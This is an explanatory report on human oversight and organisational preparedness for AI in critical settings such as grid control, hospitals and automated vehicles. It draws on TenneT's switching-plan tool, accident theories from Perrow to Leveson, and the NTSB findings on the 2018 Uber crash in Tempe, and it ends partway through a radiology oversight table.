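# Human oversight and organisational preparedness for AI in critical settings

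## AI in safety-critical work and the organisations that run it

Hospitals, electricity networks, railways and air traffic services use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast events, rank risks and recommend actions. These are critical settings, where a failure can kill people or interrupt an essential service. The operating organisation is the hospital, utility, transport company or agency that uses an AI system in its own work, known in European Union law as the deployer. Because AI systems make mistakes, operating organisations assign people to monitor the systems in use and intervene when something looks wrong. This task is called human oversight, and anyone assigned to it is an overseer, whether at the controls or at a distance.

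Whether an overseer can catch a mistake depends heavily on the employer: how much time the job allows, who has the authority to stop the system, how managers receive bad news, and what staff can still do without it. Researchers call the whole arrangement a socio-technical system, meaning the technology together with the people, rules, incentives and institutions through which an organisation uses it. A routine planning task at a Dutch grid operator is a fair example.

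### A switching plan for tomorrow

TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and in large parts of Germany. Every evening its Dutch operators check whether the next day's expected power flows will overload any line, both with all equipment working and after the loss of any single element, which engineers call the N-1 case. In one part of the 110-kilovolt grid, where cheap land has attracted solar parks, the operators now have to intervene more often and run the lines closer to their limits.

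Grid operators can sometimes relieve an overloaded line without building anything or paying a power station to change its output. Lines meet at a substation on metal bars called busbars. If an operator opens the switch that connects two of these bars, the substation splits electrically in two and power takes other routes. There are far too many possible combinations of switch settings for anyone to work through by hand. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that TenneT put into its control room to search them.

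The software calculates the flows for every permitted configuration of nine substations at every time step of the day, and keeps configurations that stay within safety limits for long stretches. It then builds a graph in which each node is one configuration at one time. Each link between nodes has a penalty, which is a weighted sum of line loading, the number of switching actions and a few other drawbacks. The path with the lowest total penalty is a switching plan for the whole day. The software repeats the search with many weightings to find plans that balance low loading and simplicity differently, then groups similar plans and keeps about 20 to 30. A dashboard compares these plans for the operator, who chooses one, possibly using information that the calculation lacked.

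Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. This is an early figure from the developers of GridOptions, most of whom work for TenneT, and they left the analysis of a large set of congested days to a later article. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review of research in the field, confirms that the tool has been deployed and lists it as the first decision-support tool of its kind in real control rooms.

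TenneT chose to give its operators a fixed shortlist of plans instead of running the full search each evening. The search took too long, and a new set of unfamiliar plans every day risked overloading operators, who had to understand each plan thoroughly before applying it. Engineers run the search separately on past days, go through new candidates with the operators, and update the list at longer intervals, for example once a month. In the evening, the software only tests the shortlisted plans against the next day's forecast.

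After choosing a plan, an operator still has to carry it out. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) sat with TenneT's operators while they reasoned aloud. They describe the operator giving directions for a switching action by telephone and organising the plan with colleagues in the control room, at substations and at other companies. One operator can talk to only a limited number of these people at the same time.

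Suppose that the forecast understates tomorrow's solar output, and that the plan with the best figures would overload a line. The software cannot correct this because the forecast is one of its inputs. An experienced operator might notice that the numbers look odd for a clear day in June, but she might equally accept the plan because the last thirty worked. People tend to follow an automated recommendation, or to overlook what the automation did not flag, without adequate checking, which psychologists call automation bias. She is more likely to catch the error if the shift leaves her time to open the detailed tables and if a colleague with doubts would voice them. She also needs a fallback, a way to do the task when the AI system is off, wrong or unavailable. The obvious fallback here is the set of plans that operators knew before the tool arrived, but it helps only while somebody still knows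 how to use them.

A shortlist that suited last year's conditions may also suit next year's less well, because new solar parks change the power flows. AI systems that learn from data have the same problem, which engineers call drift. They gradually lose accuracy as the conditions of use move away from those on which the developers built them.

Technology, human oversight, safety culture and preparedness interact in this decision. The technology includes the forecasts and switches on which the software depends. Safety culture is the shared habits and expectations that determine how an organisation treats risk, doubt and bad news. Preparedness means the plans, staff, equipment and practice in place before an incident. According to socio-technical theories of accidents, a weakness in one of these can make another ineffective. For example, an operator's authority to reject a plan is of little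 use if nobody has practised running the grid without it.

### The Purdue model and the kinds of AI at each level

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and signals. Engineers often map an industrial system with the Purdue model, which ranks the system's parts by their distance from the physical process, from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. The table below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with partner agencies. The document covers potential as well as established uses of AI.

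| Level | What is there | Examples of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators and other devices that touch the process | Mostly a source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers that regulate one process or line | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and control systems for one process or line | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
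| 3: site-wide supervision | Monitoring and support for a whole site, with archives of past measurements | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Computers for corporate processes and decisions | Language models and AI agents for office workflows; threat detection across OT and business data |

Levels 0 to 3 typically use predictive machine learning, in which a model trained on past measurements forecasts values or detects unusual ones. Large language models, which generate text in response to ordinary-language requests, are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the operator has exported from the OT network.

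GridOptions operates at level 3 because it recommends actions to operators, but its first version uses search and optimisation rather than a predictive model or a language model. Its developers mention machine learning only as a way to speed it up later. It still counts as AI under the US legal definition that CISA adopts, which covers any system that turns machine and human inputs into predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This definition is very wide, and surveys that ask companies whether they "use AI" are similarly vague.

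The levels matter for oversight because they indicate how many people are likely to see a wrong output before it affects a machine. Several people may see a language model's bad answer in a planning office before it affects a pump, whereas a faulty model inside the pump's own controller may affect it before anyone sees the output.

Language models have started to move from the office towards the control room. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) offers a free test version of aLLarMa, an assistant that lets operators query alarm and network data in plain English and returns structured summaries. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), from a US national laboratory, presents a similar alarm tool with an AI model that runs on the premises. The German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST showed its assistant, GridCompanion, to grid engineers in Leipzig in April 2026. The German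 electrical engineering association VDE (2026) says GridCompanion runs entirely on the grid operator's own infrastructure and supports analysis without intervening in operations.

None of these announcements includes results from daily use. EPRI and VDE both describe software that reads and explains information while a person acts. Even with this division of work, an operator who reads a summary instead of the full alarm list could miss something the summary left out, and under time pressure she may not be able to check.

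### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers use three phrases for the human role in these systems. A human in the loop approves each action before it takes effect. A human on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, and can override it. When the human is out of the loop, nobody takes part in routine operation, but people still choose the system, set its limits and have to deal with its failures.

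GridOptions keeps the operator in the loop, and so do the traffic management systems that propose new routes to railway dispatchers after a delay. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists optimisation systems that alert human supervisors when conditions turn adverse, which would put a human on the loop. It also lists AI agents that respond to cyberattacks autonomously, which could leave no human involved in routine responses. The note gives these as examples of what infrastructure operators may use and does not record what they have installed.

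Operators from the grid, rail and air traffic sectors have worked with academics on a finer division. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, separate three modes:

- AI-assisted full human control. The software gathers and combines information and may suggest decisions, but only the human acts.
- Joint human-AI decision-making. Both observe, decide and act, and each needs to know what the other is doing, when and how.
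- Full AI-based control. The human directs autonomous functions towards a goal and ideally never reaches inside them. If a fault occurs, the arrangement must be able to drop back to a lower level of automation so that a person can intervene in detail.

These modes do not match the three phrases exactly. AI-assisted full human control is human in the loop. In joint decision-making, one operator may approve some actions and only supervise others within the same hour, and a single label for the whole system would hide this change in role. Full AI-based control falls between human on the loop and human out of the loop, depending on how closely the human watches. An organisation that has to write job descriptions and train people will probably find it more useful to ask who does what for each kind of action than to label the product.

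Leyli-abadi and colleagues place GridOptions in the AI-assisted mode and argue that it should stay there until it has proved reliable, robust and explainable. They expect it to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance because it shows operators the strengths and weaknesses of several plans, rather than a single recommendation to accept or reject. This is plausible, but their paper is conceptual and does not report a test of it. They acknowledge that the tool still lacks a measure of its uncertainty and that operators cannot enter their own plans for comparison.

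The phrase "in the loop" also doesn't indicate how much time the operator has. Koster and colleagues found that operators' decisions depend strongly on how certain the forecast is and how much time is left to act. As the forecast hour approaches, certainty increases but the time left shrinks. The evening before, an operator has time to compare plans. In a scenario the researchers wrote for a sudden equipment failure, the operator restricts the software to one region and a calculation of under five minutes, then picks a plan from the results. She approves the action in both cases, but she can check much less in the second.

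### How widely operating organisations use AI

The best official figures for health care come from the United States. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health record in 2024, up from 66 percent a year earlier. Among these users, about nine in ten used it to predict inpatients' health risks, and fewer than half used it to recommend treatments. Use grew fastest in administrative work, where the share using it for billing rose from 36 to 61 percent.

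The average conceals a wide spread:

| Type of US hospital | Share using predictive AI, 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 86% |
| Independent | 37% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 96% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 59% |
| Customer of the leading records vendor | 90% |
| Customer of any other records vendor | 50% |

Four in five hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that supplies their records system. Many hospitals therefore seem to get AI through software they already have, though this kind of survey cannot show whether the vendor leads hospitals to adopt AI or whether richer hospitals simply buy both.

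The 71 percent may be somewhat high. About half of the hospitals responded, and Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences such as size and ownership, but they left out hospitals that answered "don't know". Their definition also includes uses such as predicting missed appointments. The fieldwork ended in September 2024, which is a long time ago in this field. Generative AI, which produces text or images, was already spreading by then. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5 percent of hospitals in the same 2024 survey had it in their records system and another 24.7 percent planned to add it within a year.

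The European Union's statistics on energy are more recent but less detailed about operations. According to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, 34 percent of electricity and utility companies used at least one AI technology in 2025, compared with 20 percent of all companies. Transport and storage was among the sectors generally below 12 percent. The 34 percent does not show how many utilities use AI in control rooms, because it counts a utility that uses AI only to draft letters the same as one that uses it to plan switching.

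*Network Topology Optimisation*, a benchmarking study by Great Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, found that tools like GridOptions were partly operational at 13 transmission operators, with savings of up to $100 million. Only a handful of operators had begun to add machine learning. The tools remained in test environments or gave control rooms limited support, usually through a separate team that ran the simulations and advised control-room staff.

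There is little evidence outside such specialist studies. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes how little is known about where infrastructure operators deploy AI, how far they depend on it and whether they have safeguards for its failure. RAND Europe is now working with the UK's AI Security Institute on indicators that would let regulators and operators track all three. The most detailed evidence for this work comes from energy and water.

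## How accidents arise from the whole organisation

After an accident in a critical setting, investigators can usually name the last person who might have prevented it, such as a Dutch grid operator who approved a bad switching plan. Since the 1980s, sociologists and safety engineers have argued that the explanation should also include other people's earlier decisions about forecasts, staffing, alarms and budgets, because those decisions affected how likely the operator was to notice the problem.

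Researchers disagree about how much an organisation can do to prevent accidents. Some think that certain technologies will produce accidents however well people run them, while others point to organisations that have run dangerous technology for decades with very few accidents. Engineers have tended to set that dispute aside and ask which controls were missing. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and investigators published enough detail to apply each of these accounts to the crash.

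### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and built a general theory from it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He looked at two properties of a technology. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot follow at the time. Tight coupling means that each step quickly sets off the next, leaving little room to stop or substitute something. Macrae (2022) explains in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* that complexity lets a small disruption grow unpredictably, and coupling lets it spread in ways that are hard to prevent.

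A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but usually has time to correct a mistake in one department. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow concluded that sooner or later several small failures would combine there in a way nobody had foreseen. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the design of the system, not because they are frequent.

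Perrow also thought that these systems make contradictory demands on management. Staff who face an unfamiliar combination of failures need freedom to work out what is going on, but when events move fast they need drilled responses under central command. He doubted that any organisation could provide both, and recommended giving up nuclear power.

An AI system can add to both properties, since people find its errors hard to predict and it can act faster than they can. Macrae's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs reacted to each other and caused a trillion-dollar fall in the US stock market that lasted about 36 minutes. But coupling also depends on how an organisation uses the software. TenneT's GridOptions tool is loosely coupled to the grid when an operator has an evening to compare plans, but much more tightly coupled when she has only minutes to respond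 to a sudden equipment failure.

Perrow's theory is hard to test because he offered no agreed measure of complexity or coupling. A supporter can therefore classify a system as complex and tightly coupled after it has failed, and attribute a long safe record to luck.

### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. They spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at an electricity company. They found that even the most junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck could suspend flight operations on seeing a danger. Authority moved to whoever knew most about the immediate problem, and returned to the usual hierarchy when the pace slowed. If they were right, an organisation can be centralised and decentralised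 at different times, which weakens Perrow's dilemma.

The organisational psychologist Karl Weick explained that this could work without chaos because people who have absorbed the same assumptions and priorities can act independently but consistently. He and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described habits of such organisations, including a preoccupation with failure, a reluctance to simplify and deference to expertise over rank. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, cites the excellent safety records of the Navy's nuclear carrier and submarine communities as evidence for this school, and notes that some scholars want to apply the model to autonomous weapons.

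A hospital or utility may not be able to copy an aircraft carrier's methods. The Navy trains constantly, has many people on deck and doesn't have to make a profit. The Berkeley researchers also chose organisations that already had good records, so their work shows what reliable organisations do but not whether less reliable ones do the same things. With AI, a supplier may also update the software before staff have learnt how the old version fails.

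### Sagan on redundancy, and the overseer as a backup

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools using the history of US nuclear weapons and concluded that Perrow's account fitted it better. The absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to support the high-reliability researchers, but in the archives Sagan found a series of close calls, and organisations that had reasons to hide their mistakes rather than learn from them.

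In one close call in 1968, a US bomber crashed near the early-warning radar base at Thule in Greenland. The Air Force had been flying bombers over Thule as a backup, so that if the base went silent, commanders could tell a broken communications link from a Soviet attack. If the bomber had hit the base, it could have cut the link and been mistaken for a Soviet attack, which was the error the flights were meant to prevent.

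High-reliability researchers regard redundancy, meaning duplicate equipment or a second person checking, as one of the main ways to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. Sagan accepted that it often works, but in this book and a 2004 article he described several ways it can backfire. A backup adds complexity, and it may fail from the same cause as the thing it backs up. People may relax because they assume somebody else is checking, and managers may respond to the extra protection by taking more risk.

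An organisation that assigns a person to check an AI system is adding redundancy. Suppose the software is wrong in 1 case in 100 and an independent reviewer misses 1 error in 10. Then 1 case in 1,000 goes wrong. If the reviewer relies on the same forecast as the software, or has grown used to the software being right, she may miss half the errors, and 1 case in 200 goes wrong. Now suppose managers, reassured by her presence, start using the software on harder cases, where it errs 4 times in 100. If she still misses half the errors, 1 case in 50 goes wrong, twice the error rate of the software alone in its original use. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why knowing that there is a human in the loop isn't enough to judge how safe the arrangement is.

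An overseer is therefore most useful when she has information the software lacks. An organisation should also hesitate to treat her presence as a reason to remove other protections, at least until it has measured how many errors she catches.

### Rasmussen's layers

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, thought that studying operators alone would miss most of what determines risk. In a 1997 article on risk management, he drew society's control of a hazard as a stack of layers, from government through regulators, the company, its managers and its staff to the physical work. Laws, budgets and instructions pass down the stack, and reports about how the work is really going have to pass back up. Without those reports, people at the top regulate the work based on an outdated understanding of it.

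Rasmussen then asked why safe practices erode. Workers have some freedom in how they do a job, within three boundaries beyond which the company loses too much money, the workload becomes intolerable, or an accident becomes likely. Managers press for lower costs, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the work towards the accident boundary, which is generally the hardest of the three to see.

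In a grid company, for example, a planning manager might save money by updating the shortlist of switching plans less often. A shift leader might let operators skip the detailed tables on busy evenings. Neither would know what the other had done, and either change might be harmless alone. Rasmussen advised making the boundary of safe operation visible and teaching people to work safely near it, because an extra safety margin tends to disappear under the same pressures.

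Rasmussen's diagram explains existing work better than work that has yet to be designed. *Development of Rasmussen's risk management framework for analysing multi-level sociotechnical influences* (2022) adapts it for future automated workplaces and includes a tool that helps designers consider more than the person and the machine.

### Leveson's STAMP, worked through a switching decision

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned this layered view into an engineering method. She named her accident model STAMP, for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, and set it out at length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes her description of safety as "a system property, not a component property". A system can kill someone even when every part works as its designer intended.

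STAMP treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a regulator, acts on a process to keep it within safe limits. The controller needs feedback about the state of the process and a model of how it behaves. Accidents happen when the controllers together fail to keep the process within its limits, often because a controller's model no longer matches reality. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies system safety to AI as a socio-technical system, so the analysis includes a company's rules.

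To use the method before an accident, analysts first name the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the controllers and the feedback between them, and list the control actions that would be unsafe. Leveson lists four ways an action can be unsafe: the controller does not take it when it is needed, takes it when it is dangerous, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it for too long. Finally, the analysts ask what could lead a controller to do each of these.

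Suppose the loss is a blackout and the hazard is an overloaded power line. An AI system recommends a switching plan. An operator approves it and directs the switching by telephone.

| Unsafe control action | The software's recommendation | The operator's approval and instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given when needed | The forecast understates solar output, so the software finds no overload and recommends nothing | The operator is busy with another fault and approves nothing before the line overloads |
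| Given when unsafe | The software recommends splitting a substation while a line that the plan relies on is out for maintenance | The operator approves the plan because her screen still shows that line in service |
| Wrong time or order | The software finishes its calculation after the solar peak has begun | The operator tells staff to split the substation before they have moved a circuit to the correct busbar |
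| Wrong duration | The software recommends keeping the split all day, although the flows reverse in the evening | The operator rejoins the busbars early to leave a simpler grid for the next shift |

Approval protects the grid only against bad recommendations. If the software misses an overload, it recommends no plan, so there is nothing to reject. The company would need another way to find missed overloads, such as a separate check with a different forecast, or an engineer who examines a sample of the days on which the software recommended nothing.

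If the operator approves a plan that relies on a line under maintenance, telling her to be more careful would probably achieve little, because the software and her screen may both take the line's status from the same out-of-date record. Feeding both a live measurement from the line would help. The company could also require the software to withhold a plan if the status data are too old, and set a deadline after which the operator must use a fallback plan if she has not approved anything. To avoid leaving a split in place too long, the company needs to name a person who has to end it.

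Leveson's method does not show how likely any of these failures is. Analysts can produce a very long list, and they still have to decide which items deserve money. Their findings also depend on whom they ask. An analyst who never talks to the substation staff may leave the wrong switching order off the list.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its automated driving system in the car. An employee, whom Uber called a "vehicle operator", sat in the driver's seat to oversee it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The timings below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle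 Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened in the car |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object, and the software treats it as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
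| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The classification returns to unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The software classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the software starts a plan to slow gradually |
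| 0.02 | The vehicle operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never recognised that she was crossing the road. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. Uber had also not designed it to predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk.

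Uber deliberately delayed hard braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When a hazard called for very hard braking, the software waited one second to check it again. Uber expected the vehicle operator to intervene during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began. If the hazard remained, the software would brake hard only when this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

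Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two companies believed that their radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety centre, also found that the Volvo system avoided a dummy or slowed the car significantly.

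That left the vehicle operator, who had a television show streaming on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

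The operator had driven the same route in automated mode 73 times. People tend to monitor automation less closely when it keeps working, which researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB concluded that Uber had no effective measures against it. When she began training, Uber's cars carried two people, one watching the road and another recording events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017 the company replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that General Motors' self-driving affiliate, Cruise, used two people per car.

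Without the colleague, the operator had no second person to help watch the road, or whose presence would have discouraged watching television. A camera pointed at the driver's seat, but managers rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even with these occasional checks, they found 18 vehicle operators who had broken the phone rule in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of the operator involved in this crash.

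Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees and no safety department. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also acted as safety manager. The company had no formal safety plan and no document that assigned responsibility for assessing risks. It applied its drug-testing policy loosely and did not test the operator when it hired her or after the crash.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. This account is broad, but the ranking matters because a reader who stops at the probable cause will learn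 that the operator watched television but may not learn that her employer had planned to rely on her for emergency braking.

### Macrae's five sources of risk

Macrae reanalysed the crash to build a general framework for failures of AI and autonomous systems. He coded 48 documents, including the NTSB's files, Uber's safety reviews and 23 press reports, and sorted his findings into 24 patterns under five headings: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The framework is called SOTEC, after their initials.

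| Source of risk | What it covers | Examples from Uber |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structural | How parts of the system depend on each other | Misclassification prevented path prediction, which delayed the emergency response until only the operator could act |
| Organisational | Supervision, expertise and safety management | One operator instead of two; no safety plan; little state regulation |
| Technological | What designers made the equipment able and unable to do | The braking delay; the disabled Volvo system |
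| Epistemic | What the organisation knows and fails to learn | Operators often met pedestrians crossing mid-road, but engineers did not prepare the software for them |
| Cultural | Shared values and beliefs about what matters | Reported pressure to accumulate miles; a belief that people can stay vigilant for hours |

The framework helps show how one kind of weakness contributes to another. According to press reports that Macrae cites, Uber's leaders wanted to increase the number of automated miles, which encouraged them to put one person in each car. They also wanted smoother rides, and removed some emergency braking a few days after setting a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. On this account, the company's priorities shaped its software, and both discounted warnings in similar ways.

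Much of the evidence for the epistemic and cultural parts of Macrae's framework comes from journalists' sources inside the company and is weaker than the NTSB's timings. The headings also overlap. Macrae discusses the loss of the second operator as an organisational, epistemic and cultural matter, and the framework gives no way to decide which aspect was most important. He describes the framework as an early step in building a theory from a single case.

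His hospital example suggests that the framework may apply more widely. Developers trained a model to decide which pneumonia patients needed admission, and it rated those with asthma as lower risk. These patients had done better in the data, but only because the hospital always sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who knew of that practice could have spotted the danger, which the accuracy figures would have hidden. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) extends SOTEC to AI in health care and adds patterns of resilience that may counter the risks.

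In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers have still not learned the lessons of earlier disasters. They call for traceability, so that people can trace a safety requirement to whoever is responsible for meeting it. At Uber, a vehicle operator was responsible for braking in an emergency, but nobody had the job of checking that she could do so.

### What each theory would have changed

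Perrow's theory would have directed attention to the test conditions. Uber was running unfinished software at up to 45 mph on a public road, where a misclassification could lead to a collision within seconds. Lower speeds and closed tracks would have loosened the coupling. When Uber resumed road testing in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and drove at no more than 25 mph. Perrow might have approved of this change, though he might still have asked whether these tests belonged on public roads.

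High-reliability researchers would have looked for people with the authority to halt testing and for managers who wanted to hear about failures. Macrae cites press reports that Uber's staff could not ground the fleet, and that serious incidents, including one in which a test car drove on the pavement, went unreviewed for days. After the crash, Uber allowed any employee to request a suspension of testing for safety reasons.

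Sagan's argument about redundancy fits the crash especially well. In principle, the car had three protections: Uber's software, Volvo's braking and a trained person. Uber disabled Volvo's braking, restricted its own, and relied in an emergency on the person, who no longer had a colleague beside her. Each decision had a technical or commercial reason, but together they left only the human operator as protection, and the NTSB describes people as very poor at monitoring automation. An analyst following Sagan would have asked the company to justify each removal without counting on the operator.

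Rasmussen would have seen the 18 phone violations as a sign that work had moved close to the accident boundary. Supervisors knew about them, but the company had no safety manager to connect them with the decision to halve the crew, and Arizona's officials did not require any information about either. A manager responsible for safety across the company could have seen that inattention was fairly common among vehicle operators just as the company was coming to depend more on their attention.

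Leveson's method would have produced the most specific list. The software did not command hard braking, a control action, when it was needed. The alarm came too late, 0.2 seconds before impact. Managers did not use a camera that could have supplied feedback about the driver. Uber later corrected all three. It removed the braking delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also restored the second operator and, after working with Volvo on the radar interference, left Volvo's braking switched on.

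The theories therefore agree on much, including that Uber needed to know whether its vehicle operators were watching the road. They differ most over what would be enough. Leveson and the high-reliability researchers give a company ways to continue more safely, while Perrow and Sagan give reasons to doubt that another safeguard will work as planned.

### Hindsight

All of these analyses start from a known outcome. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know how an event turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely than people who do not know. Those who know the outcome are largely unaware that it affects their judgement. In a statement attached to the NTSB report, the agency's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and said the sequence of events was predictable except for its exact time and place.

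In February 2018, a manager at Uber had some reasons to disagree. The fleet had driven that 11-mile route about 50,000 times. Company records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Fatal crashes are so rare that half a million miles without one doesn't prove much, but this might have looked like a good record at the time.

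A fairer test of whether Uber could have foreseen the crash uses only what people knew at the time. Vehicle operators regularly met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it with motorised dummies. Managers had already caught operators using phones. The engineers who suppressed the braking had designed the system to rely on the vehicle operator. A few days before the crash, according to a press report that Macrae quotes, a manager advised colleagues "do not drive the cars more than is necessary". On that evidence, the company could have anticipated this type of accident, even if nobody could have estimated its probability.

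Studying an accident in hindsight also leaves out comparison cases. Other developers may have had inattentive drivers and missing safety plans without killing anyone, but agencies would have had no accident to investigate. Investigators can therefore learn from a single crash how weaknesses combine, but not how often the same weaknesses lead to harm.

### Oversight of automated vehicles since the crash

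Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, published testing guidance in July 2018, and state officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had influenced it considerably. A developer that wanted a permit had to describe how it would deal with fatigue and inattention. To test above 25 mph, it had to put a second person in the front seat or give a single operator enhanced training. The scheme was voluntary, but by late 2019 all six developers testing in the state had permits, and officials had asked each for more information before granting one.

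Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. The state did not change its rules for other companies, and the NTSB pointed out in November 2019 that they could still test there exactly as Uber had. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. Sixteen developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and check whether they included adequate monitoring of vehicle operators.

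In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. In Rasmussen's terms, the order improved the flow of information up to the regulator, but only after a crash. The NTSB had wanted developers to show in advance how they would keep an overseer attentive, which the order did not require.

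## How people monitor an AI system and step in

Even an attentive overseer can fail to stop an AI system's mistake. The information she needs may not be on her screen, she may misread it, or she may understand it but have neither the time nor the authority to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities by describing oversight as a loop with four steps: monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene.

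The framework came out of a 2025 seminar in Germany for specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective only if it makes harm from the AI system less likely or less severe. In the simplest case, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do. Finding individual errors in a system that seems to be working is harder. Their most demanding goal is for a person to overrule bad outputs and accept good ones so reliably that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

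### The oversight loop in a radiology department

Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that examines CT scans of the head for bleeding. It highlights suspicious areas, gives a probability of haemorrhage and can move urgent scans up the queue. A radiologist then interprets the scan and writes a report. The researchers call this the task layer, which includes the job itself, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. An oversight layer surrounds it and consists of the people who watch for risks and their own tools, rules and working time.

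Suppose the software fails to mark a small bleed. The radiologist monitors the software by comparing its output with the image and with what she knows about the patient. She assesses the risk of sending this patient home untreated, decides to overrule the software, and intervenes by describing the bleed in her report and phoning a neurosurgeon. Then she goes back to monitoring, which now includes checking that her intervention worked.

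A clinician who reads scans with AI software is both its user and its overseer, so she has to look for disease and for the software's mistakes at once. Because she sees only one scan at a time, she can correct a mistake in that scan but can't tell from it whether the software often misses small bleeds. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers.

| Step | Real-time layer: one scan | Systemic layer: many scans | Compliance layer: rules and contracts |
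| --- | --- | --- | --- |
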